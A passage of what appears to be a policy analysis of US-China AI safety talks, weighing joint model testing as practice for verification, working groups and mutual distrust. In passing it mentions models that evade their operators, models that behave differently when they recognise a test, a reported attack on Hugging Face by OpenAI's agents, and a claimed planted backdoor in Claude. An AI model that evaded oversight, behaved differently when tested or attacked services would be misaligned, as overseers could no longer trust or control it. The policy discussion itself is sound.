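Kimmel himself thinks treaties are unlikely in the near term. He would start with a working group on one or two subjects that shares information at low cost and moves towards technical cooperation. He also wants governments to consult AI companies and safety organisations, because they have much of the expertise, while officials keep the power to decide. Company testers could join official preparations through these consultations, so his proposal makes more use of their experience than his poll alone suggests.

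### Proposals that stop short of a treaty

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would reduce the risks of its own systems out of self-interest, whatever the other does. Engagement would help both build safer systems and let each see what the other is doing, since leaders who know nothing about the other side's tests will assume the worst. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus.

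Sheehan wants confidence that the other side understands the risks, which is different from confidence in its intentions. If Chinese officials say they take a risk very seriously and test for it, the Americans can't take their word, but a long conversation often shows whether somebody has worked through the problem. Officials who can't explain how they would recognise a model that evades its operators have probably not tested for this.

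This would produce some of the familiarity that joint testing is supposed to produce, and it requires far less effort. But it helps little with verification, because inspectors need to know what a state has done, and a government that understands a danger well is also better able to hide a violation. Sheehan says his approach may prove insufficient and would then need to change quickly. States could change faster if somebody had already worked out how to test together, so the two ideas complement each other, though Sheehan does not make that argument himself.

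He would allow technical exchanges when they improve safety much more than capability. For example, he would probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. If direct exchanges looked too risky, he would limit the discussion to general approaches to testing. He also thinks the United States could learn from China's mandatory system for registering and testing models. That system began as a way to control information, but it has given Chinese regulators experience of testing companies' models under legal authority, which testers in a voluntary cross-test don't have.

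The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed five outcomes for the September talks. The two governments would open an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns, define a "genuine security threat" narrowly, and set up a working group with a date for its next meeting. They would also declare that research on aligning and controlling AI should be public, and the presidents would issue a joint statement on the danger of losing control of AI.

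The proposed working group comes closest to the idea of joint testing as practice for verification. Officials, scientists, AI companies and safety groups from both countries would explore what the Chinese phrase about joint testing means. What they learned could inform US talks with allies, which would have to happen before the United States seriously considered any joint scheme with China. If the group's work led to an actual test, the people who ran it would already be working alongside officials who might one day negotiate. The think tank's main purpose is to slow the most dangerous development, and it does not present the group as practice for inspectors. The reported results of the September summit included something like the red phone and a date for more talks, but no definition of a threat and no group on joint testing.

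It also wanted the Americans to open the talks with a technical briefing on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and to take questions. This would have been another kind of useful practice. American officials would have had to decide how much to disclose about an embarrassing failure, and the Chinese side would have had to judge whether the account was complete, much as inspectors judge a declaration.

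The think tank is rather too hopeful in saying that America has mostly met Yuyuan Tantian's demand to regulate its own companies first. It points out that Washington had held back or restricted the release of some American models, that state prosecutors were investigating OpenAI, and that an Illinois law will require outside audits. But those audits do not start until January 2028. The administration also keeps its framework for judging models secret, as the think tank itself complains, so Chinese officials can hardly confirm that it works.

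Dong, at Tsinghua, proposes that scientists from China, the United States, Europe, Singapore and elsewhere decide together which abilities to test, what evidence to require before release, and how outsiders can check without seeing the weights or trade secrets. She says a test by one side's companies would not persuade the other. Nobody in Beijing can separate an evaluation system built around closed American models from the interests of the companies that make them, and a Chinese safety pledge without outside checks offers little reassurance in Washington, however sincere it is.

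Dong's position supports preparing early but weakens the case for leaving the preparation to companies. She also thinks that old inspection records offer only limited guidance, because AI models are opaque, change quickly and may behave differently when they recognise a test. Verification would therefore have to be continuous, independent and jointly designed. A cross-test between two companies over a few weeks meets at most the last of these conditions. It would be much closer to what she describes if the companies invited scientists from other countries to repeat it each year under the same rules.

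### People who doubt a treaty or distrust the other side's laboratories

Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", although he thought Trump's belief that America is ahead gave Trump more freedom to approve talks. Bessent said on 8 September that the United States could not pause because China would not. These doubts challenge the assumption that states will want rules they can check, which is the first step in the argument that joint testing is practice for verification. They don't rule out that an accident could make states want such rules. The Safe AI Forum's researchers want the two countries to prepare together before there is a treaty.

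Some supporters of talks give reasons that would worry Beijing. Former American officials argued in July that a dialogue would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls under Biden, thinks China sees the talks as a chance to win concessions. He would pair the talks with tighter export controls so that America could write the rules it thinks best and then push China to adopt them, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. A joint test offered on those terms would look to Chinese officials like the trap Sullivan described.

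Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, argues in the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes the dangers of AI seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. She also expects that after a major AI accident China would share little about what had happened, as it did with COVID-19. If she is right, the incident channel could fail after such an accident, and inspectors would have to rely on information gathered before it.

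Distrust also extends to the AI laboratories, whose staff would carry out a cross-test. CISS, the security studies centre at Tsinghua, reports that Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude after a Chinese government database listed a flaw in it as a planted backdoor. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by a DeepSeek researcher who does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the most advanced AI available to everyone. One researcher's post is weak evidence of what his colleagues think, but it spread widely in China.

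American agencies' suspicion of Chinese testers is more technical and concerns the copying of models. *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy advanced models by training on their answers. In a cross-test, a Chinese company would also put thousands of unusual questions to an American model and keep the answers long enough to grade them. The parties would need a way to tell testing from copying, such as grading on a machine that neither side can copy from.

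Many Chinese developers would also have to start almost from nothing. The research group Concordia AI found that only five of China's ten leading developers had reported safety test results with any release in the past year, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), an opinion article in favor of mutual visibility rather than a deal. The others may test in private, but a partner would have no published scores to compare with its own. Anthropic has blocked Chinese-controlled companies from its services since 2025 on national security grounds. To test Claude under an agreement, a Chinese developer would first need an exception from Anthropic and probably approval from the US government.
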